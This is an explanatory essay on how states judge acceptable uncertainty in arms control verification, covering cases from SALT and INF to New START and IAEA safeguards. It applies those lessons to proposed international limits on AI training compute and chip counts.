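# How much verification uncertainty states accept in arms control, and what trust means for verifying limits on AI compute

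## What verification is, and why some doubt always remains

Verification in arms control means gathering information and using it to judge whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. The United States and the Soviet Union developed much of the practice in their nuclear treaties, and international agencies now do similar work on civilian nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. None of this work can provide certainty, so a government has to decide whether to sign an agreement it cannot fully check or go without one. Governments would face the same decision over artificial intelligence (AI). Several groups of researchers have proposed international limits on the computing power used for the most capable AI systems, but no such limit appears to be in force as of December 2026.

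Doing without a treaty carries risks too. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, retells with some approval an exchange between a US senator and Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. The senator said the phrase "adequately verifiable" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if told her husband was adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on "the alternative offered". Without a treaty, the rival may build what it likes, and the government may also know less about what the rival is building. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, records that Senator Jon Kyl warned in November 2009, weeks before the START treaty on strategic nuclear arms expired, that the United States would lose a significant source of information about Russian forces. Signing a treaty is also risky, because a state that keeps a rule while its rival secretly breaks it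 can fall behind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think governments may refuse to limit their own AI work for that reason.

### From rule to response

Verification starts with a rule, and the rule's wording determines how hard compliance is to check. According to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, a complete ban is almost always easier to check than a limit, because any forbidden item found is a breach. That helped persuade the negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles to ban them entirely instead of letting each side keep a few. A limit on computing power lacks this advantage, because an inspector who finds a hall full of AI chips can't identify a breach without knowing how many chips the party may own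 and what they are doing.

Next, the parties declare what they have. The party that must show it complies is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each side is both, so a government must normally accept the same inspections it demands of the other. Declarations give the verifier a list to check against. It can visit and count what is on the list, but it must also search for anything the prover has not declared. Getting the list can be hard. Krass counts the agreed data base in SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, as an important achievement, and the lack of one held up the Vienna talks on troop cuts in Europe for years.

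The next step is monitoring. States rely first on national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used without entering the other party's territory. States would use these with or without a treaty, but many arms control treaties protect them by forbidding the parties to interfere with them or deliberately hide things from them. On-site inspection, by contrast, needs the host's consent and happens only under an agreement.

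Analysts use the raw data to work out what the other side is doing, and someone then has to judge whether it is complying. SALT II forbade either side to change the throw-weight of an existing missile (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. Krass suspected that the instruments of the time could establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. An analyst can report such a figure but cannot settle whether it amounts to a violation, and Woolf describes that judgment as essentially political.

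The last step is the response, which can range from silence (sometimes to protect an intelligence source) or a quiet question to public accusation, retaliation or withdrawal from the treaty. Krass places the response outside verification proper, but it still matters to the design, because detecting a breach too late for anyone to react is little better than never detecting it. Some understandings still consist only of a rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of military AI decisions, but that neither government has explained how this will work.

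### Missed breaches and false alarms

A verifier can miss a real breach or raise a false alarm. The detection probability is the chance that the checks reveal a breach if there is one, and the false alarm rate is the chance that they indicate a breach when there is none. Verifiers want a high detection probability and a low false alarm rate, but when the evidence is noisy, the two tend to rise and fall together.

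Suppose, as an invented case, that a verifier measures the power use of 100 data centres and gives each a suspicion score. Honest sites score 0 on average and cheating sites score 2, and in both groups the scores scatter around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier has to pick the score above which it raises an alarm. If 99 of the sites are honest and one is cheating, the choice looks like this:

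| Alarm above a score of | Detection probability | False alarm rate | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | about 50 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | about 16 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | about 2 |

No row is free of error. In the middle row, only about one alarm in twenty is real, even though the test seems fairly accurate, because honest sites are so much more common than cheating ones. Better evidence helps. If an improved sensor raised the average score of a cheating site to 4, an alarm line at 2 would catch 98 per cent of breaches with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The trade-off between missed breaches and false alarms therefore depends on the evidence available, and a verifier can ease it by buying better instruments, adding a second source or asking the other party for an explanation.

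Krass gives a real example from eavesdropping. An agency that monitors communications usually listens for certain key words, or certain pairs of sender and receiver, and ignores the rest. Narrowing this set makes relevant messages easier to spot but increases the risk of discarding something vital. If the agency keeps the set broad and leaves the sorting to analysts, false alarms travel further up the chain before anyone removes them, and removing them takes more time and skill.

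False alarms also do political damage. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union or its allies of using a toxic weapon known as "yellow rain", and critics suggested that intelligence analysts had misread the evidence. Krass thought that even conclusive proof of a natural cause would not undo all the harm the accusation had done. A government that sets its detection threshold low enough to catch every violation should expect more such episodes, and each one reduces the goodwill the agreement depends on.

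### Why the doubt never reaches zero

Krass wrote his study, subtitled *How Much Is Enough?*, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) when the US Senate had left several signed arms control treaties unratified. Western governments were declining to sign others, most often saying that they could not yet verify them adequately. In the preface, the institute's director, Frank Blackaby, wrote that "total certainty is unobtainable" and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant.

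Some doubt remains partly because, as a matter of logic, evidence can't prove that a party has kept a rule everywhere. One undeclared missile is enough to prove a violation, but finding a thousand sheds empty doesn't rule out a missile in the next one. Krass concludes that no verification system, whatever its technology, can satisfy a government that insists on proof of total compliance.

The other reasons for doubt are practical. Treaty language leaves room for honest disagreement, and instruments have limits. More inspection also costs money and exposes secrets, and each party bears both burdens because it is a prover as well as a verifier. UNIDIR and VERTIC give the example of the chemical industry, where continuously watching every plant in the world would provide a relatively high level of assurance at enormous expense. They judge a mix of declarations, data analysis and random inspections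 to be sufficient and much cheaper. Such a system leaves residual uncertainty, which is the chance that a breach goes undetected despite all the agreed checks.

A would-be cheater also faces uncertainty, because it cannot be sure whether its breach will go unnoticed, or for how long. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue in their handbook that even a low level of verification can therefore deter cheating. This is plausible, but they support it with reasoning, not measurements. They also concede that deterrence fails against a party that does not mind being caught.

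### AI chips, training runs and compute caps

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes text, images or other data. A training run is the computation that produces a model or develops it further. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised AI chips running for months. Developers, the companies and institutions that train models, keep these chips in data centres, which are large buildings with high-capacity power supplies and cooling. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing power.

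Compute is the processing work the chips do, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures speed. Total work depends on both speed and running time, so a few chips running for a long time can do as much work as many chips running briefly. A compute cap can therefore limit either the FLOP used in one training run or the number of chips a party may operate. A later section gives the arithmetic connecting these two limits.

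There are two reasons to cap compute. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, calls training compute a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do, because the most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in limits that work.) The second reason is that chips are physical objects, expensive and hard to make, which people can count, whereas algorithms are ideas and code that people can copy for free and carry in their heads.

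AI chips also depend on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch has traced to an owning company. Outsiders have learned a good deal without a treaty, though knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish where they are.

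The proxy can also become less accurate as algorithms improve. Developers then need less compute to reach a given capability, so a cap that once covered every dangerous training run may come to miss some. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of cap as a separate question from compliance. A verifier might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a run stayed under a certain number of operations, but showing that the number was the right one would still take a separate analysis.

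### Counting chips, knowing what they do, confirming reports

Discussions of compute caps often run together three tasks that need different evidence.

Counting chips means establishing how many there are, where they are and who holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into tracking new chips as they leave the factory and finding existing ones that nobody has declared.

Most chips that answer users' requests can also train models, so verifying what chips do means identifying their workloads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would allow existing services such as ChatGPT to continue but forbid large-scale training. Its inspectors would therefore have to tell permitted workloads from forbidden ones on the same hardware. One measure it suggests is restricting the speed of the connections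 between chips, which makes the two kinds of workload easier to tell apart.

Verifying a developer's report means testing a specific claim, such as that a model came from a particular training run that used certain data and a certain number of FLOP.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and faces a cap on the FLOP in any single run. Even a perfect count of the chips would not show whether they were used for one giant forbidden run or thousands of small lawful jobs. A developer could report one run accurately and leave out a second. Close monitoring of the known data centres would expose the second run only if it took place in one of them. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for verification both that the declared uses of compute are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden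 ones. They believe states could eventually achieve this, but warn that many of the tools do not yet exist or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them.

### What sets the tolerance for doubt

If some doubt is unavoidable, a government has to decide how much to accept, and it cannot decide from the detection probability alone. Krass asks whether a verifier should insist on a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret nuclear test, or accept 30 per cent on the assumption that even those odds would deter a potential violator. He finds no objective answer. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four things to consider: how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily others could respond, and what political benefit the treaty would bring. The last is Brown's point about the alternative. The other three concern the importance of the rule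 and the credibility of the party.

Risk is the probability of a successful violation multiplied by the harm it would do. A verifier can therefore accept a fair chance of missing a breach that changes nothing, but very little chance of missing a significant violation, one large enough to alter the other parties' security.

A state's credibility matters because the verifier's conclusion depends partly on how likely it thought cheating was before the check. The check in the middle row of the table has an 84 per cent chance of detecting cheating and a 16 per cent false alarm rate. If the verifier initially put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent, a check that raises no alarm lowers that to about 1 per cent. If it initially put the chance at 50 per cent, the same result lowers it only to 16 per cent. Two governments can therefore read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether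 it is enough.

Views on how strict verification should be differ in the weight they give to how much a violation would matter and how likely the other side is to cheat. American administrations of the 1970s sought "adequate" verification, which gave priority to how much a violation would matter. The Reagan administration's "effective" standard reflected deeper suspicion of the Soviet Union. Others have held that an agreement can work with little inspection if the parties have strong enough reasons of their own to comply.

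## The view that checking is enough if it catches breaches that matter

US governments have usually considered an arms control treaty verifiable if the United States would detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the violator's gains. Such a treaty could be worth signing even if smaller breaches might go undetected.

The case for the standard starts from what a treaty is for. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University wrote for a mock Senate hearing, argued that verification has no value apart from the treaty it protects. A government wants to keep its rival's forces below a certain level because larger forces would threaten it. If a breach leaves the balance of forces unchanged, missing it does little harm, but requiring a system strict enough to catch it might make the treaty impossible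 to negotiate.

The time a breach takes matters as much as its size. Suppose two rivals agree to keep no more than 1,000 missiles each, 200 extra missiles would change the balance, and a secret factory could make 50 a year. The cheater would need four years to build enough. If the other side could match the extra missiles within a year of discovering the factory, it would have three years to discover it. Checks with only a 40 per cent chance of exposing the factory in any one year would have a 78 per cent chance over three. But if 50 extra missiles were enough to change the balance, the cheater would need only one year, and the other side would have no time to find the factory and still respond.

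### From "foolproof" to "adequate"

American governments had once asked for much more. Krass describes an early US plan under which an international authority would control all development and use of atomic energy. The United States would keep its right to make nuclear weapons until a workable system of control was in place. In 1950 President Truman was demanding "foolproof" measures based on on-site inspection, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a critical account for the conservative Heritage Foundation. By the late 1960s, reconnaissance satellites let the United States watch Soviet missile sites without Soviet consent, and it began to discuss limits that would have been unthinkable a decade or two earlier.

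The standard for the SALT talks of the 1970s was "adequate" verification, which Woolf defines as high confidence of detecting evidence of militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that experts spoke of adequacy instead of "verifiability" because "verifiability" implied an absolute capability that nobody could attain. They graded their confidence in adequacy on a five-step scale from high to very low, a usage the Service traced to Harold Brown's 1979 Senate testimony on SALT II. *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (Aspin, 1979) applied the standard to that treaty and concluded that US surveillance could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating it.

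Milburn and Watman considered verification adequate if it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". To support their confidence in SALT II, they calculated the chance that the United States would miss a new strategic weapon. Such a weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could watch every stage except research. Even if it had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing the weapon at each of the other four stages, the chance of missing it at all four was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Since a major programme took at least ten years, they thought timely warning very likely.

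Their calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, which is doubtful because a state that has learned to hide its test preparations has probably also learned to hide its factories. In the extreme case, a state that hid one stage would always hide the rest, and its chance of escaping detection would be 50 per cent. The long timetable is the stronger part of their argument, because it gives analysts many chances to notice a mistake.

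A judgment that verification is adequate can also go out of date. According to a paper released in 2025 by the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency, the verification measures in the arms control agreements of 1972 and 1974 were those that officials "deemed adequate" based largely on experience from the late 1960s. The two sides concluded the agreements nearly a decade after developing the weapons they covered.

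### What Nitze meant by "effective"

Reagan administration officials considered the old standard too weak. They believed that the Soviet Union might break a rule even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it seemed to tolerate such breaches. Woolf says their new standard, "effective" verification, therefore covered some lesser violations as well as militarily significant ones. Dewey describes the change differently, saying that the new standard emphasized on-site inspection.

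On 15 December 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Paul Nitze explained at the National Press Club what the president meant by effective verification. Nitze had led the US delegation at the start of the INF talks. He said the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and, if it had, "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". The State Department's printed text of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

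Nitze's definition is almost the same as the 1970s one. He used similar words at the Senate hearings on the treaty, where he spoke of responding "effectively" and so denying the other side the benefit of its violation. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* takes this testimony from a later Senate report. Woolf also finds the two standards hard to tell apart in practice, especially when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate.

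In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker brought lesser violations back into the definition. At the hearings on the START treaty, he repeated Nitze's words, then added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to US security. This gives the standard a second purpose, since a series of small breaches might show that a party is testing how much it can get away with, even if no single breach matters much.

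In practice, SALT II and the INF Treaty differed most in what inspectors could do. In a text from May and June 1988, now in the Reagan Library (1988), the Reagan administration said that a treaty "cannot be based on trust" and listed its aims for INF verification as confidence in the agreement, deterrence and timely detection. The Carter administration could have accepted all three aims, but it had no treaty right to send inspectors into Soviet missile bases.

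### Choosing limits that someone could check

Negotiators can meet the standard by improving the checks or, as in SALT, by choosing a limit that is easier to check. The damage a missile can do depends heavily on its warheads, but satellite photographs could not show how many were under its nose cone, and Moscow refused the on-site inspections that might have revealed the number. Missile silos and submarines were large enough to photograph, so the two sides agreed to count launchers.

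Counting launchers left out how many warheads each missile carried, which was important. Dewey complained in 1987 that the United States still did not know whether the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads, fourteen, or more. A hundred missiles with fourteen or more warheads each would carry at least 400 more than a hundred with ten, but the launcher count would be the same. He quotes Amrom Katz, an earlier critic of SALT, on the negotiators' dilemma: they did not want to include anything they could not verify or exclude anything militarily significant.

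SALT II, which the United States never ratified, went further in requiring weapons to be designed for verification. Woolf explains that if similar weapons came under different limits, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles, each side had to build them with differences visible from outside. The treaty also forbade either side to hide the radio data from missile tests, known as telemetry, when doing so would impede verification, but it did not say which data the verifier needed. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's book, points out that the treaty accepted both the encryption and the interception of telemetry while giving only a vague test for when encryption went too far.

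Negotiators sometimes set limits finer than their instruments could measure. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical paper, reported that the United States knew the volumes of existing Soviet missiles only to within about 10 per cent, although SALT II allowed new ones to be no more than 5 per cent larger. Even if a slightly larger missile would hardly threaten anyone, as a defender could answer, a 5 per cent limit still invites accusations that neither side can settle.

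The INF Treaty avoided the counting problem by banning a whole class of missiles. Inspectors could count the declared Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor the output of the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the missile that most worried NATO. They could not search wherever they liked, and Nitze said in his speech that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of ruling that out, and the administration did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access in the United States.

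He accepted the gap because missiles are of little use without supporting activities. Soviet forces could not flight-test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, so verification did not depend on finding the missiles themselves. He testified to the Senate that a secret force of significant size would carry great cost and risk, "with steadily decreasing reliability" (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*).

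START, signed in 1991, needed more inspection because it limited long-range missiles and bombers instead of banning them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed several limits within the overall totals, including 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles and 1,100 on mobile ones. It also listed extensive inspections and an exchange of unencrypted telemetry. Woolf adds that each side could make random, short-notice visits to deployed missiles to check that they carried no more warheads than declared.

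Bombers were harder to verify because crews can change their loads quickly. In late 1987 the Soviet negotiators accepted an American idea to count each type of heavy bomber as carrying a fixed number of cruise missiles, whatever it actually carried. Nitze thought this reduced the verification problem and suited the way air forces operate. It also made the official total less accurate. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* notes that START's bomber rules allowed an actual force significantly larger than the nominal 6,000 warheads.

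The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans an entire class of weapon but permits the industry that could make it. Nitze had raised this difficulty in 1987, when he spoke of a "dual-capable chemical industry" and of protecting secrets unrelated to weapons during inspections. The convention requires states to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, opens relevant civilian plants to routine inspection, and lets one party request a challenge inspection of another. Inspectors do not watch every plant all the time because of the cost, as UNIDIR and VERTIC explained.

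| Treaty | What it limited | What nobody could fully check | Why governments accepted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and SALT II (1972, 1979) | Missile launchers and, in SALT II, heavy bombers | The number of warheads on each missile | Satellites could count launchers, and Moscow refused on-site inspection |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all banned | Whether any missiles remained hidden away from declared sites | Hidden missiles would lose military value without tests, training and bases |
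| START (1991) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | The actual load of every bomber and missile at a given moment | Fixed counting rules and random visits left little room for a large excess |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical weapons, all banned | Everything that every civilian chemical plant makes | Constant monitoring would cost too much, and declarations with inspections could deter cheating |

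### The 150-kiloton test limit

The standard is harder to apply when the evidence is a measurement with a large margin of error. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. For years each side had to estimate the other's tests from distant seismometers. These record the magnitude of a tremor, which analysts convert into an explosive yield with a formula of this form:

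m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is the rate at which magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, and a depends largely on the rock around and beneath the test site. American analysts knew their own site in Nevada best, but the rock there absorbs more seismic energy than the rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a larger tremor than an American one of the same yield, and analysts had to subtract a correction, called the bias, from its magnitude.

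A small error in the bias correction has a large effect on the estimated yield. If b is 0.75 and the correction is too small by 0.2 magnitude units, the formula overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of nearly 280. Readings also vary at random from one explosion to the next, and American officials in the 1980s commonly put the uncertainty of a single distant estimate at about a factor of two. On that basis, the estimate for a 150-kiloton test could fall anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. This random error averages out over many tests, but an error in the bias correction remains because it shifts every estimate in the same direction.

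Several Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, and US agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, says they split three to three. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought a violation was likely, while the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not. The dispute was over the bias, and Hafemeister says the value in use was much too low. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation.

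In 1988 the two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, which involved burying a cable close to the explosive and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gave the yield without any assumption about how distant rock carries a tremor. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after these measurements and a better correction for the geology. A new protocol that year gave each side the right to measure the other's tests in a similar way when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and the treaty finally entered into force in December.

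Hafemeister believes that politics shaped the 1987 finding. He argues that an accusation of cheating eased the pressure on the United States to follow Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He worked for one of the agencies that rejected the charge, so he is not a neutral source, but the later withdrawal of the charge supports his view of the science. The case also shows that governments do not only make accusations about breaches that would change the military balance. A test somewhat above 150 kilotons would probably not have changed it, yet the charge stood for about three years.

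### Numbers fixed in advance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, decides in advance how much missing material would matter. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb.

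The agency's timeliness goals are to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. It also sets detection probabilities for its sampling, traditionally about 90 per cent where it wants high assurance and 50 or 20 per cent where it will accept less.

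The choice of quantity determines how much work the inspectors must do. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and a state that wants 8 kilograms empties four of them. The number of containers inspectors must open at random is approximately

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of containers, d is the number emptied and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. With N at 100, d at 4 and β at 0.1, inspectors must open 44 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. If the significant quantity were only 2 kilograms, the state would need to empty just one container, and inspectors would have to open 90. (The example assumes that the state empties containers completely. If it took a little from each, inspectors would need precise measurements as well.)

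Fixing the numbers in advance makes it harder to adjust them to suit a particular accused state, but they are still open to dispute. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. The agency itself estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in about seven to ten days, well under the one-month goal, so an inspection system could meet that goal and still give the warning too late.

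### Who decides what is significant

The United States and the Soviet Union were not bound by any such numbers when they judged compliance with their treaties. UNIDIR (2019) explains that each side gathered its own evidence and decided for itself whether the other was complying. The treaties set up consultative bodies to discuss disputes, but no independent organisation to rule on them. A government could therefore call the same breach insignificant or dangerous, depending on whether it supported the treaty.

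The argument over the SS-20 in early 1988 gave critics some grounds for suspicion. The Soviet Union had declared about 650 of these missiles. According to a New York City Tribune report in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech, the CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 before the declaration and raised their estimate to 700 afterward. The Defense Intelligence Agency put the number at 1,000 to 1,200. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that superiors pressed the agency's director to lower his figure because it threatened ratification, and that he refused. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, suggested at the hearings that someone had "cooked" the books.

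Helms said the Soviet Union might have been hiding up to 300 SS-20 missiles. At three warheads each, they would have carried up to 900, more than the 856 that Hafemeister says the United States removed under the whole treaty. Such a force would be hard to call insignificant at first. Nitze answered that the missiles would not stay usable for long without flight tests, and two defence secretaries, Frank Carlucci and his predecessor Caspar Weinberger, made the same argument. None of them appears to have said publicly how quickly the missiles would become useless. Still, the government's later record gives Helms's claim little support. The violations that Hafemeister reprints from its 1993 compliance report do not include a hidden SS-20 force, and he describes most of them as sloppiness or disagreements over procedure.

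The same argument came up in 2010 over New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the State Department, in a classified assessment, considered potential Russian cheating insignificant because of the size of US nuclear forces. The senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked why the United States had spent time and money negotiating the treaty if it expected Moscow to violate it. Senator Kit Bond, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said in a statement in the Congressional Record that there was "no doubt" in his mind that the United States could not reliably verify the 1,550 limit.

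Critics also argued that the size of breach considered significant should fall as the permitted forces shrink. The Heritage Foundation said the START checks were meant to ensure that cheating would not matter under a ceiling of 6,000 warheads. An extra 300 warheads would be 5 per cent of that total but 19 per cent of the New START limit of 1,550. A government that cuts its forces but keeps the same tolerance for error therefore accepts a larger relative risk.

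Supporters of New START replied in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty. It quotes a letter in which the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating". Gates reasoned that American submarines at sea and any bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia had, and that the United States could load more warheads onto its own missiles if it needed to. The military commanders named in the letter shared this assessment. On this account, a breach's significance depends on whether it would let the violator escape retaliation, which is a specific military question that critics can examine.

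The committee also used statistical reasoning to explain what inspectors could learn from opening up to ten missiles a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that Russia has 200 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. Ten random inspections have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and three years of inspections have about a 96 per cent chance. If only two missiles carry extra warheads, the chance is about 10 per cent in one year and 27 per cent over three. The inspections meet the standard because they are good at catching large-scale cheating, even though they often miss small-scale cheating.

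Bond and the committee were answering different questions. New START let Russia put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type, so a few inspections could not establish the total across the force. The committee conceded that one missile with too many warheads would be hard to interpret, since it might reflect a clerical error, and claimed only that cheating on a militarily significant scale was unlikely to stay hidden. Someone who thinks it is enough to detect cheating on that scale can accept Bond's facts and still vote for the treaty, though anyone who thinks a treaty is verifiable only if its exact limit is verifiable will side with him.

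Gates's argument makes it unclear why the United States needed a limit at all, because if American submarines would survive whatever Russia built, almost no number of extra Russian warheads would be significant. The committee answered that the treaty had other benefits. Inspections and notifications let the United States see how Russian officers handled their weapons, and the committee thought this openness had been immensely important for stability. The Senate also kept some control over the judgment through a condition, in the Congressional Record (2010), that required the president to certify each year that US monitoring was sufficient for effective verification and timely warning.

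Lawyers draw a similar line between minor and serious breaches. Ifft, in a paper for the Deep Cuts arms control project, contrasts technical violations, such as late reports or mistakes in a declaration, with what the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls a "material breach", which affects a treaty's object and purpose. He thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification. Dewey wrote in 1987 that the American debate over how to answer Soviet violations showed that detecting a breach does not guarantee a quick or firm response. The response Gates described relied on weapons the United States already had. A country without such weapons in reserve would need earlier warning of the same breach, and might have to treat a smaller one as significant.

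## The view that untrustworthy parties must meet a stricter standard

Robert Gates judged possible Russian cheating under New START by the harm that extra warheads could do, but General Kevin Chilton, who then led US Strategic Command, said any secret Russian deployment would concern him "due to the political significance of deliberate Russian cheating". Dodge (2025) quotes him in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research group that favours strong nuclear forces. She thinks the State Department avoids the subject of Russian cheating until events force it to speak.

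On this view, a verifier should hold a party that has cheated before to a stricter standard. A deliberate breach, however small, shows that a government is willing to break its word, and it may do so again where more is at stake. If a determined cheat could evade the checks, the other parties should not sign. Secretary of State James Baker accepted part of this argument in 1992, when he said that "effective" verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

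Whether a breach shows that a state is untrustworthy depends largely on whether it was deliberate. A late notification may be a sign of bad faith, but it may also come from a disorganised ministry. A secret missile programme is much harder to explain as carelessness, so people who hold this view usually base their case on a few large breaches.

### The case for judging a party by its record

Dewey argued in a 1987 paper for the Heritage Foundation that equal inspection rights would leave the United States and the Soviet Union with unequal knowledge, because American society was open and Soviet society was closed. Moscow could learn a good deal about American compliance from newspapers, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources on Soviet compliance. Dewey also thought the Soviet record had disproved some assumptions of the SALT years, including that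 the mere possibility of detection would deter violations and that any secret gains would be too small to matter.

He also worried about cheating before a treaty began. The Soviet Union did not publish figures for its weapons but accepted or rejected Western ones. If it accepted an American estimate of 440 SS-20 launchers when it had 800, a 50 per cent cut would leave it with 400 instead of the 220 the West expected. It would gain 180 launchers without building anything that satellites could detect. The INF Treaty later dealt with part of this problem by requiring declarations and banning the missiles outright.

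*The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring 1999), another Heritage paper, applied the strict standard to a ban on all nuclear test explosions. Seismometers have trouble detecting very small underground tests, and newspapers had just reported that US intelligence could not determine whether Russia had carried one out on 8 September 1999. Spring argued that weak checks could be worse than none, because he feared that governments would take a lack of detections by the test ban's elaborate monitoring network as proof that nobody was testing. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, so nobody assumes that compliance is being checked.

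Spring also objected that enforcement would fall to the UN Security Council, where Russia or China could veto any action against itself. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, six days after his paper.

His warning about silence is fair, but a monitoring agency can reduce the danger by stating the smallest explosion it can reliably detect. The network has also done better than he suggested. It has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first, in 2006, which was probably smaller than one kiloton. Smaller events are harder to identify. In February 2026 a US assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, citing a seismic event of magnitude 2.75. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2026) reported that he also accused China of "decoupling", or muffling an explosion, usually by setting it off in a large cavity.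 China denies breaking its testing moratorium, and more than five years after the event the two governments still disagree about what it was.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) goes further than either Heritage paper and opposes negotiating limits with Russia and China, though he favours talking to both governments. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official who is now vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, thinks the two countries want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, and will therefore use agreements to gain an advantage. He believes the Soviet Union did this after signing the 1972 treaty against missile defences. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best where it is needed least, as between the United States and Britain or France.

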